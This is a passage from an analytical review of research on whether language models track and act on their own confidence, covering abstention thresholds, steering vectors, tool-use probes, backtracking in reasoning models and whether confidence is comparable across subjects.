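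### Which mistakes the model can correct

When Gemma answered again, its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the gain must come from the evaluation, because greedy decoding rules out improvement through random sampling. But the first prompt required an answer without reasoning or explanation, while the second answers often discussed the question and included some reasoning. Writing down a few relevant facts may have been enough for Gemma to produce the right answer.

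Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Its stated confidence did not predict which new answers were right (AUROC 0.524). A probe at the line break did better, with an AUROC of 0.614. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to correct a mistake.

The effect is small. A classifier using only the words and lengths of the question and answer predicted whether second answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.585, though not necessarily on the same 856 questions. The probe did somewhat better in Qwen, at 0.679. It did much better on the sentence task, at 0.862, but a changed answer on that task can only be one of the two remaining labels.

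### Doubt without a separate evaluation

Kumaran and colleagues say that a first-order system cannot conclude that it made an error, because its confidence is always highest for the answer it chose. This is true of the moving dots task, where there are only two answers and confidence in the chosen one cannot fall below 0.5. Trivia questions have many possible answers, so the chosen answer's probability may be well below 0.5.

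A model could reject its own answer without evaluating it separately from producing it. Suppose that it gives Vienna a probability of 0.40, Prague 0.35 and Graz 0.25. Under greedy decoding it outputs "Vienna". If someone then asks whether Vienna is correct, the model could output "no" based on the same probabilities, which imply a 60 percent chance that Vienna is wrong. Vienna would still be more probable than either of the other cities.

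The evidence for a second-order signal therefore comes from which answers Gemma rejects, not from the fact that it rejects some. If its verdicts were based on the same probabilities as its answers, the wrong answers it rejected would mostly be those to which it had given a low probability. But Gemma's log-probabilities did not predict its verdicts on wrong answers at all.

The strength of this evidence depends on the log-probabilities, which reflect an answer's wording as well as its meaning. Gemma's answers were typically one to three tokens long, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

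It would be better to sample many answers and count how many agree with the one the model gave. Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question, but they counted how many matched the true answer, as an estimate of P(IK). When the model's answer is wrong, this count can be the same whether the model usually repeats that answer or rarely does.

For instance, suppose Gemma wrongly answers "Vienna" to two questions. For the first, 18 of the 20 samples say Vienna and the other 2 are also wrong. For the second, 5 say Vienna and 15 name various other wrong cities. The estimate of P(IK) is zero for both questions, even though Gemma favours Vienna much more strongly for the first. A first-order account predicts that Gemma will be more likely to reject the weakly favoured answer. The analysis could test this by including the number of samples that agree with Gemma's own answer. If stated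 confidence and the activations still predicted the verdicts equally well, the case for a separate evaluation would be much stronger.

The result about corrections is also compatible with a single set of probabilities. If the true answer is Prague, a model with probabilities of 0.40 for Vienna and 0.35 for Prague has a good chance of correcting itself, but it would not if Prague's probability were 0.02. The probability of "Vienna" is the same in both cases, so it cannot predict which correction will succeed, but activations that reflect the runner-up could. The number of samples that match the true answer is a suitable control here. When Kumaran and colleagues included this count, the activations still improved predictions of whether the second answer was correct. But they do not report that analysis separately for the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, where success is hardest to predict.

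The objection does little to weaken the evidence from the intervention experiments. The swaps show that the stored evaluation influences Gemma's rating, wherever that evaluation comes from, and the blocking experiments show that it reaches the final colon partly through the line break. The failed interventions just before the answer are still evidence that Gemma does not simply carry its original probability forward.

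Gemma could instead use the question and the finished answer to recompute how likely it would be to give that answer. The result would usually agree with the original preference but could sometimes differ. This might already count as a second-order evaluation by Fleming and Daw's broad definition, but it would fall short of what Kumaran and colleagues have in mind when they compare the evaluation to recognising a wrong name after failing to recall the right one. Their comparison requires a different kind of computation, and a low correlation with token probabilities is not enough to establish that Gemma performs one. However, a functional epistemic feeling may not need such a computation, since the human feeling of knowing does not seem wholly separate from retrieval.

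## Whether the signals control what models do

In the experiments on Gemma's stored evaluation, the researchers always asked Gemma to rate its confidence or to say whether its answer was right. A person's doubt leads her to check a sum, look something up or admit that she doesn't know, even when nobody asks how sure she is. A model with a functional epistemic feeling would also have to act on its confidence, for example by abstaining, searching or rethinking.

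### Abstaining from difficult questions

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention in four phases. It used 1,000 difficult four-choice factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010.

In Phase 1, the model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to its choice and rescaled it, using a separate set of questions, to match the model's accuracy more closely. They call the result calibrated confidence. They also showed the model its answer in a new prompt and asked for its verbal confidence.

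Phase 2 used the same questions but added a fifth option, which was to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered 63.7 percent of the questions correctly in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it abstained on 56.6 percent, answered 30.0 percent correctly and got 13.4 percent wrong.

The researchers modelled these choices with a threshold rule. Leaving out their control variables, it is

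P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − T)/τ))

Here C is the model's confidence from Phase 1, T is the confidence at which it abstains half the time, and τ sets how gradual the change is around that point. For GPT-4o, the estimates are about 0.77 for T and 0.20 for τ. The rule predicts abstention on 73 percent of questions where confidence was 0.57 and 27 percent where it was 0.97. The exact threshold is uncertain because the published coefficients imply a value close to 0.77 for the statistical model with all the control variables, but 0.56 for the one with confidence alone.

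Confidence predicted abstention much better than did the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, or a numerical summary of the question's content. The standardised effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any of these controls. But two of the controls were weak. The content summary captured only 23 percent of the variation in the representation it came from, and the Wikipedia search failed for 32 percent of the questions.

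GPT-4o also gained little from abstaining. It was right on 69.1 percent of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 63.7 percent when it had to answer everything. Its Phase 1 confidence had an AUROC of 0.746. If the confidence values for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, answering the same number of questions but picking those with the highest confidence would have given about 82 percent right. GPT-4o's confidence therefore contained much information that its abstentions did not reflect.

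The other models differed widely in how often they abstained:

| Model | Right in Phase 1 (%) | Abstained in Phase 2 (%) | Right when it answered in Phase 2 (%) | Estimated threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 56.6 | 69.1 | 77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 27.2 | 57.1 | 38 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 | 82.0 | 76.7 | 74 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8 | 43.8 | 71.4 | 68 |

Confidence predicted abstention in all four models. The researchers left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions.

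### Abstaining without a threshold

A model could produce this pattern without comparing its confidence with anything. Suppose the abstention option, "5", has a logit of 3 on every question. The model gives its best answer if that answer has a logit of 5, but outputs "5" if the best answer has a logit of 2. It abstains in the second case because the abstention option has the higher logit, just as it would choose any other option with a higher logit. Sceptics make a similar objection to experiments in which animals decline difficult trials.

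On this account, the strength of the best answer affects whether the model abstains, so the signal has some control over behaviour. But it has this control only because abstaining competes with the answers as another possible response. That competition would not lead a model to check its work or open a search engine.

### What steering Gemma shows

To find out whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's activations at the last token of the Phase 2 prompt, just before it chooses. For each question, they first calculated a margin:

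m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C₅

The margin is Gemma's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. The researchers took 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the steering vector.

They then tested it on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of them. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the rate rose to 66.5 percent with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0 percent with the strongest towards high confidence.

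The effect is large, but it isn't clear that the vector represents confidence. In the large-margin group, Gemma's average confidence was 0.64 in its best answer and 0.12 in abstaining. In the small-margin group, these were 0.29 and 0.27. The two groups therefore differed both in how sure Gemma was of its answer and in how close it was to outputting "5". Adding the vector might simply make "5" less likely.

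The accuracy figures don't settle this. As steering raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5 to 93 percent, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. Accuracy would fall if steering made Gemma willing to answer with less confidence, but it would also fall if steering simply pushed Gemma away from "5", because questions with fairly strong answers would switch first and those with the weakest answers last.

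The researchers addressed the problem with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attributed 67 percent of the effect to a shift in confidence, which they measured as the change in the margin. They attributed 26 percent to a change in policy, meaning a change in how often Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence.

This analysis cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Gemma always outputs its most probable option, so it abstains exactly when the margin is negative. Any intervention that makes Gemma start or stop abstaining must therefore change the margin, whether or not it changes anything that could properly be called confidence.

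For example, suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.37, the other three answers share 0.38, and abstaining has 0.25. An intervention that only adds 1 to the logit of "5" raises the probability of abstaining to 0.48. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of the best answer falls to 0.26. The analysis would record a large loss of confidence in the best answer, although its logit has not changed. The same arithmetic helps explain why confidence in answering and confidence in abstaining moved in opposite directions under steering, with a correlation of −0.89.

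Kumaran and colleagues make a similar point elsewhere in the paper. They decline to use Phase 4 confidence as a cause of abstention because it was measured with the abstention option present, so it already reflects the decision to abstain. But the mediation analysis uses confidence measured under the same condition.

The experiment still shows that steering along a direction in Gemma's activations can make it abstain more or less often. Steering worked best at layer 31, halfway through the network, which is some evidence that the vector does not write directly to the output. But Gemma could already represent a tendency to abstain by that layer. A better test would construct the vector from Phase 1 activations, when there was no "5" to choose, and apply it in Phase 2. The researchers used Phase 2 activations so that the vector would capture confidence as it operates when abstaining is possible.

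### What the other phases add

Phase 1 confidence avoids this problem because models could not abstain in Phase 1, so it cannot include the probability of abstaining. It predicted abstention in all four models, so whatever it measures exists before a model has the opportunity to abstain. However, this evidence is only correlational.

Gemma's activations in Phase 1 contained more information about later abstention than its confidence did. The activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers accounted for calibrated and verbal confidence, and 0.75 after they also accounted for the probabilities of all four answers. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a richer representation of confidence than either measure captures, but they say the nature of the extra information is an open question.

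Competition between the options could explain some of it. The probabilities measure only how the four answers compare with one another, so logits of 4, 3, 2 and 1 produce the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1. But if "5", the option to abstain, has a logit of 3, the model answers in the first case and abstains in the second. The activations may therefore reflect how strongly the answers are supported overall, which the probabilities leave out. Adding the raw logits to the analysis would test this.

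In Phase 4, the researchers told the models when to abstain. They asked each model to choose an answer, silently rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and output the answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold. Otherwise, the model was to output "5" to consult an all-knowing adviser. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

GPT-4o abstained more often when the threshold was higher and when its Phase 1 confidence was lower, and the two effects were about equally strong. At the same level of confidence, it could therefore answer under one instruction and abstain under another, which would not happen if abstention were a fixed response to confidence.

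GPT-4o did not follow the instruction accurately. If it had, it would have been equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold matched its confidence. Its actual point of indifference was roughly

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80 percent confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 46 percent. At 60 percent confidence, that point fell to about 10 percent. DeepSeek followed the instruction much more closely, reaching that point at a threshold of about 76 percent when its confidence was 80 percent. But its behaviour changed very gradually around that point. Under the fitted rule, at 80 percent confidence and a threshold of only 36 percent, it still abstains about a quarter of the time.

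The results don't show that the models compared their confidence with a threshold, as the instruction describes. GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen output a single option number with no written reasoning. A higher threshold number in the prompt might simply raise the logit of "5", without changing how the models choose between "5" and the answers.

Whether Gemma acted on the threshold also depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most reliably at a threshold of 100 percent. This selection did not take confidence into account, so it does not explain why confidence predicted abstention.

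### Verbal confidence also predicts abstention

Verbal confidence helped predict abstention in all four language models even after accounting for the probabilities behind the answer, which it should not do if abstention depended only on those probabilities. In Phase 2, adding verbal confidence to a statistical model that already included calibrated confidence and the controls raised its pseudo-R², a measure of fit between 0 and 1, from 0.153 to 0.215 for GPT-4o and from 0.143 to 0.207 for Gemma. In Phase 4, the increase was 0.031 to 0.035 for GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen, but only 0.002 for DeepSeek.

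Kumaran and colleagues think this supports a second-order signal, since a model has to evaluate its own answer to give a verbal rating. They add that the pattern alone does not establish that such a signal exists.

Verbal confidence was also a poor guide to whether answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across the models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated confidence. In Gemma, it barely separated right answers from wrong ones but predicted free abstention better than calibrated confidence did. Most of what verbal confidence and abstention have in common in Gemma therefore isn't information about correctness. For example, both might reflect how obscure a question sounds, and the weak controls for content cannot rule this out.

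The researchers also trained a probe to predict from Gemma's Phase 1 activations whether its answers were right. Once they had accounted for the two confidence measures, the probe's output predicted abstention no better than chance. So a state can help to control Gemma's behaviour without reliably indicating whether its answers are right, whereas a functional epistemic feeling has to do both.

### The Delegate Game

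When a model rates its confidence, it may only be imitating how people talk about such questions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids self-reports by adapting methods from animal research. In its Delegate Game, a model tries to get as many right answers as possible for its team, either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate. Before the game, the model sees 50 earlier questions and learns how often the teammate was right. A good player would delegate the questions it is less likely than the teammate to get right.

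Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025. He used difficult science questions and obscure factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. He had already tested the models on these questions separately, so he could compare each decision to delegate with the model's earlier performance.

A model might delegate a question because it would look difficult to anyone, without using any information about its own state. To control for this, Ackerman recorded surface features such as topic, question length and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Where he had access to token probabilities, he also asked the model what share of college-educated people would know the answer. He then calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly two variables are still related after removing what these features predict.

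The partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was at most 0.3 for any model on any set of questions, and few models showed a significant effect on all four sets. A model could act perfectly on its confidence and still score low on this measure if its confidence predicted correctness poorly. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's earlier answer, which he could calculate for some models on the multiple-choice questions. The strongest partial correlation with entropy was nearly 0.5, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in decisions that the surface features left unexplained.

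Surface features often predicted delegation as well as or better than the model's own earlier uncertainty, and the models often misused them. Nearly 30 percent of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they had answered those questions more accurately than average.

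In the game, a team that delegates well should score higher than either member would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on the short-answer factual ones.

Some of this weakness may have little to do with whether models can access their confidence. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate even to an excellent teammate, which Ackerman suspects is due to their training. The models' confidence may also have changed between the test and the game, since they changed their answers on nearly 30 percent of the questions they chose to answer themselves. Newer models generally did better, so current ones may do better than these results suggest.

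In the main version of the game, a model gives either its answer or the symbol for delegating, so the two could compete as the options did in Phase 2. Ackerman also tried a version in which some models had to output only whether they would answer or delegate, then give the answer in a separate step. The relation between delegation and entropy became weaker but generally remained. This is better evidence of control than Gemma's abstentions, because the delegation symbol was not competing with possible answers. The relation may have weakened because competition had contributed to the original effect or, as Ackerman suggests, because the awkward new instructions confused the models.

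### Familiar names and invented answers

In one case, researchers have found that something like familiarity inside a model affects whether it answers or refuses. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find separate features in Gemma 2 for names of films, cities, songs and athletes that the model can recall facts about and for names that it cannot. The chat version of the model tended to refuse questions about famous people when they amplified the unknown-name feature, and became more likely to invent facts about people who don't exist when they amplified the known-name feature.

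They had found these features in the version of Gemma without chat training. This suggests that chat training connected refusal to an existing way of recognising names, rather than having to create one.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) describes how such a connection works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that lead Claude to say it cannot answer are active by default. A familiar name activates "known-answer" features, which suppress the default ones so that Claude answers. When asked which sport each person plays, Claude says basketball for Michael Jordan but says it doesn't know for Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Claude invented a sport for him.

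The same failure can happen without intervention if Claude recognises a name but doesn't know the fact the user wants. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress Claude's refusal, even though Claude did not know a suitable paper.

This is the closest known parallel in a language model to a feeling of knowing that comes from familiarity. In the arithmetic experiments, familiar numbers led people to try to retrieve answers they had never learned. Claude likewise attempts an answer because the name is familiar. In both cases, the signal comes before the answer and influences whether the person or model attempts one.

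In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's account, familiarity only starts the search, and the feeling of knowing then depends on what comes to mind. Someone who recognised Karpathy's name but could think of none of his papers would usually notice this and stop, but Claude's failure to find a paper did not restore the refusal in time. The circuit also controls only whether to decline, and it responds to the name more than to how well an answer fits the question.

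Anthropic's researchers caused both refusals and invented answers by changing the features, so the evidence for this mechanism is stronger than a correlation. But their circuit diagram comes from a simplified replacement for parts of the model, and they reported that their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Searching and calling tools

A person with a weak feeling of knowing may look the answer up. A model with access to a search engine or calculator can do the same, and unlike abstaining, this can lead to a correct answer.

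In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five commercial models on 400 multiple-choice questions, some about widely known facts and others about news from after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on more than 90 percent of the news questions but only 1 percent of the familiar ones. Mistral Small searched on 20 percent of the news questions and often abstained instead.

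The first two models make a useful distinction, but they could do it by detecting that a question concerns recent events. A rule such as "search if it sounds like news" requires no information about the model's own knowledge. Pathirage and Srijomkwan describe their scores as a measure of when particular products search, not of metacognition in a strict sense.

Experiments that compare tool use with a model's own ability are less favourable. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found no consistent relation between whether models could answer a question unaided and whether they called a tool. Models used tools for questions they could already answer, and some, including Qwen3-8B, often failed to use them for questions they almost never got right.

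In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such models lack the relevant information or fail to use it. They gave six Qwen and Llama models three kinds of tasks: calculations, factual questions, and procedures such as tracing what a computer program does. Each kind ranged from easy tasks, such as naming the capital of France, to tasks that almost always require a tool, such as multiplying numbers in the trillions. They had each model attempt every task without tools and counted a tool as necessary for the tasks it failed.

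When tools were available, the models called them far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Yet a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted whether the model needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across models.

The paper's title says that models "already know" when they need a tool, but the probe may have detected features of the task instead. Very large numbers predict failure, and so do names the researchers invented. The probe worked within each level of difficulty, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.96, so it did more than distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. But every level contained 15 types of task, and a probe that recognised the types could learn which ones a model usually fails.

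Asking the models to act on this information did not work well. When told to use tools sparingly, the models made fewer calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. When told to reason first about whether it needed a tool, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent accuracy because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never made a valid call.

Sun and colleagues got better results by using the probe to choose the first sentence of each response. If the probe predicted success, that sentence said the model could solve the task directly. Otherwise, it said the model needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. However, the researchers' program, rather than the model, used the probe's prediction to control the response.

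Training could move this control from an outside program into the model itself. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes a move from programs that call a tool when a model's uncertainty is high to fine-tuning that teaches models when to rely on their own knowledge. Better tool use alone cannot show whether a trained model responds to its own uncertainty or has only learned which kinds of questions require a tool.

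Deciding whether to search also requires more than knowing how likely an answer is to be right, because an unnecessary search does less harm than a confident mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent's confidence that it should call a tool can be too high while its confidence in its final answer is too low, or the reverse, so correcting one would not correct the other.

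### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They often propose an answer, then write something like "Wait" and check it again. This resembles Thompson's two-response experiments, in which people spent longer rethinking an answer when it felt less right.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied this in Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. Most of the checking did not change the answer. Between 84 and 89 percent of the chains of thought contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed about five to nine times on average.

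The researchers interrupted the chains after proposed answers and had the model complete a sentence rating its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings to get a confidence vector. They then removed the rating sentence and applied the vector at the last token of a proposed answer.

Subtracting the vector raised the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered this probability by 22 to 34 points. When the researchers kept adding it after a proposed answer midway through a chain, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens and proposed an answer about four fewer times, with little loss of accuracy. Steering towards low confidence added about 2,500 tokens.

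This is a cleaner test than the one on Gemma's abstentions, because Cheng and colleagues made the vector from confidence ratings without using any data on backtracking. For comparison, they made a commitment vector from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It changed backtracking about as much as the confidence vector did but had much less effect on stated confidence. In Olmo, steering with the commitment vector moved the rating over a total range of 1.1 points, compared with 4.7 for the confidence vector. The two vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the confidence vector probably does more than make the word "Wait" less likely.

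The vector may still represent something broader than confidence in an answer. In Olmo, the words most closely associated with it included "flawless" and "perfected" at one end and "questionable" and "controversial" at the other. A general tone of approval might also make a model less likely to write "But". Steering with a vector made from praise and criticism of unrelated things would help rule out this explanation.

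When the researchers inserted a sentence expressing confidence in the proposed answer, the models were more likely to finish reasoning soon afterwards than when the researchers steered them at a single token. A reasoning model can therefore respond to confidence expressed in its written reasoning as well as to signals in its activations, much as people partly judge how well they are doing from their own behaviour.

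Weak steering toward confidence from the start of the chain made responses 8 to 20 percent shorter, but it lowered Olmo's accuracy on competition mathematics from 80.8 to 75.8 percent. When the steering started only after Olmo had written 5,000 tokens, accuracy was 79.2 percent. The researchers suggest that backtracking is most useful in the early steps.

It is less certain whether the models normally use this direction to decide when to stop. Their stated confidence correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether a proposal was final. The position of the activations along the confidence direction correlated more strongly in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64). In the distilled model that correlation was zero, even though steering along the same direction changed its backtracking as much as in the others.

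Cheng and colleagues warn that steering along a direction can have an effect even if a model does not naturally use that direction as strongly. They also noticed that the models sometimes stopped while still expressing doubt, and wrote that they had already spent a long time on the problem. People give up for the same reason, so stopping without confidence is not evidence against an epistemic feeling. But it does make the length of a model's reasoning a poor measure of how unsure it was.

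## Whether one signal serves many tasks and takes in new evidence

A traveller who half remembers that her train leaves at 9:40 can use her doubt in several ways. She can look the time up, or tell a friend that she isn't certain. If she is also unsure of the platform and can check only one, she can check whichever she doubts more. If her friend also remembers 9:40, she will doubt the time less.

The integration test has three separate requirements. The same signal must serve several uses. Its values must be comparable across tasks, so that a confidence of 0.7 means much the same when the answer is a date as when it is a sum. New evidence must also change the signal in the right direction and by about the right amount.

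A signal can work well within each task without being comparable across tasks. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 for right answers and 0.7 for wrong ones in history, but 0.6 and 0.4 in maths. The AUROC is 1 within each subject, but falls to 0.75 across both if the four kinds of answer are equally common, because every wrong history answer has higher confidence than every right maths answer. If the model had one of each and could check only the one with lower confidence, it would check the right maths answer and miss the history mistake.

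### A common scale for confidence in people

In *Does Confidence Use a Common Currency Across Two Visual Tasks?* (2014), the psychologists Vincent de Gardelle and Pascal Mamassian tested whether people can compare their confidence across tasks. Participants looked at striped patterns and judged either their tilt or how fine the stripes were. After two judgements, they picked the one they thought more likely to be right. They did this about as well when the judgements were of different kinds as when they were of the same kind. If each task had its own confidence scale, people would have had to convert one to the other, and their comparisons between tasks should have been worse.

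These were quick judgements of simple images, and people might have compared something both tasks share, such as how long each decision took. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have long disputed whether human metacognition uses one general resource or separate ones for different kinds of task. So a model whose confidence is only partly comparable across subjects might not be very different from people.

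In *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith (2019) explain why a mind would need a common scale. Global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialised processes, and that a content becomes conscious when a limited-capacity system makes it available to all of them. Contents from different sources meet in this workspace and may conflict. Shea and Frith argue that the workspace can combine them properly only if each comes with an estimate of its reliability.

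For example, suppose a hiker's eyes place a distant caller 10 degrees to her left and her ears place him 20 degrees to her left. If the typical errors are 2 and 4 degrees, the best estimate weights each source by one over its squared error:

(10/2² + 20/4²) / (1/2² + 1/4²) = 12 degrees

Without the error estimates, she could only take the midpoint, 15 degrees. The calculation also needs both errors in the same units. A language model faces a similar problem when what it learned in training conflicts with a document in its prompt.

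### One signal or two

Some experiments suggest that one signal in a model can have several uses. Cheng and colleagues built a steering vector from reasoning models' confidence ratings, and it also changed how often the models went back to check an answer. In Gemma 3 27B, the evaluation stored just after an answer affects both the confidence rating and the verdict on whether the answer is right. But the rating and the verdict express much the same judgment, so the result for reasoning models is stronger evidence.

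Abstention is harder to explain with the same signal. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma abstained by steering it at the last token before its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that steering the same model just before its answer had no effect on its confidence ratings. Steering did change the ratings when it was applied later, at the last token of the answer, the line break after it, or the colon just before the rating.

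Gemma may have two signals. The strength of its preference among the options could control abstention, while a later evaluation of the answer controls the rating. The two measures of confidence do behave differently. In the abstention study, the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did, and Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the ratings follow something closer to commitment. But the ratings also helped to predict abstention after the researchers had accounted for the probabilities, so if there are two signals, they are not limited to separate tasks.

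The question format could also explain the difference. The abstention study used questions with four options, so Gemma could compare every possible answer with the question before choosing. The main experiments on ratings used trivia questions without options, so Gemma had no answer to evaluate until it had produced one. Gemma could therefore be doing the same kind of evaluation in both studies, but before answering in the first and after answering in the second.

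However, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* also found the post-answer pattern on MMLU, exam questions that normally come with four options. This suggests that format isn't the whole explanation, although Gemma might evaluate all the options before choosing and its choice again afterward.

The timing of the response also differs. Gemma abstains in the next token it outputs, so only a signal that already exists can influence whether it abstains. A rating comes after the answer and can depend on anything Gemma has computed by then. Even a single signal would therefore seem to be in different places in the two experiments if Gemma updated it along the way.

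The different locations are weak evidence for two signals, because the experiments used different questions, responses and steering vectors. A better test would build a vector from confidence ratings and apply it before the choice in the abstention task. If Gemma abstained less when the vector raised confidence, the case for a shared signal would be much stronger. If Gemma did not abstain less, the result would be harder to interpret, since Gemma might represent the same signal differently at the two positions.

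Probes cannot replace this test, because in the rating experiments they could decode information about confidence and correctness from many positions where steering had no effect.

A workspace could explain how one signal serves several tasks. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a workspace-like set of representations in language models that the models can put into words. But a workspace could contain facts and plans without any estimate of their reliability, and the experiments on Gemma's ratings and abstentions do not show that confidence enters a workspace.

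Shea and Frith's argument also requires confidence to be attached to particular contents in the workspace and to affect how much weight each one gets, so a general sense of doubt would not be enough. To test this, researchers could give a model two conflicting pieces of information, lower its confidence in one by steering, and see whether its conclusion moves towards the other.

### Transfer between subjects

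Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions. These probes mostly did not work on other subjects, though we might expect them to if a model used one scale for confidence in every subject. The researchers then trained probes on three datasets at once and tested them on a fourth. The last two columns below give average AUROCs for three other datasets: SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and FEVER (claims to verify).

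| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on others | Trained on three datasets, tested on a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

New probes trained on each dataset worked, so the failures in the middle column were not due to missing information. The clearest case is HaluEval, which has a different structure and is not included in the averages. Probes from TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on it, worse than chance, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The directions for the two datasets were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08.

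Two directions can share a signal even when they are almost at right angles. Suppose right answers differ from wrong ones by g + 3a in one dataset and by g + 3b in another, where g is the shared signal, a and b are each specific to one dataset, and g, a and b are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Each direction has length √10 and their dot product is 1, so the cosine between them is 1/10. Averaging the directions from three such datasets keeps g at full strength but reduces each dataset-specific part from 3 to 1. A probe trained on all three datasets will therefore rely more on the shared signal than a probe trained on one.

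This fits the improvement in the last column, but some of that improvement may come from the similarity between two of the datasets. SciQ and CommonsenseQA both consist of multiple-choice questions, and when Cho and colleagues tested a probe on one, its training data included the other. Leaving both out of the training data would be a harder test.

GPT-2 gained almost nothing from joint training. It is the smallest model in the table and the only one without instruction training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of instruction training.

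When Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along the TruthfulQA direction, its error rate on new TruthfulQA questions fell to 52 percent, compared with 61 percent when they steered the opposite way. Random directions had almost no effect. The researchers did not test the TruthfulQA direction on other datasets, and they measured whether Qwen's answers improved rather than whether its confidence changed.

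Training on several tasks also helped Kadavath and colleagues' models predict whether they knew an answer. These results suggest that larger models have some information about correctness that is shared across subjects, but they don't show that the models use it as a common scale. When a probe trained on one dataset fails to transfer, it may have missed a shared component that the model can use because it learned from many subjects.

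Liu and colleagues found no work that tests whether a single mechanism handles confidence in all subjects. They cite early evidence from Cacioli that models' metacognitive efficiency varies between subjects. This efficiency is the ratio of meta-d′, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, to d′, which measures how well the model does the task. But a single mechanism could produce this variation if, for example, it had better information about art than about science.

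### Revising an answer after advice

The 2025 preprint *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues) tests how models respond to new evidence, concentrating on Gemma 3 12B. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026 as *Competing Biases Underlie Overconfidence and Underconfidence in LLMs*.

The researchers asked Gemma to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy. A second prompt then offered advice from a fictional language model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, opposed it or was blank. Because the adviser was fictional, the researchers could combine any advice with any accuracy.

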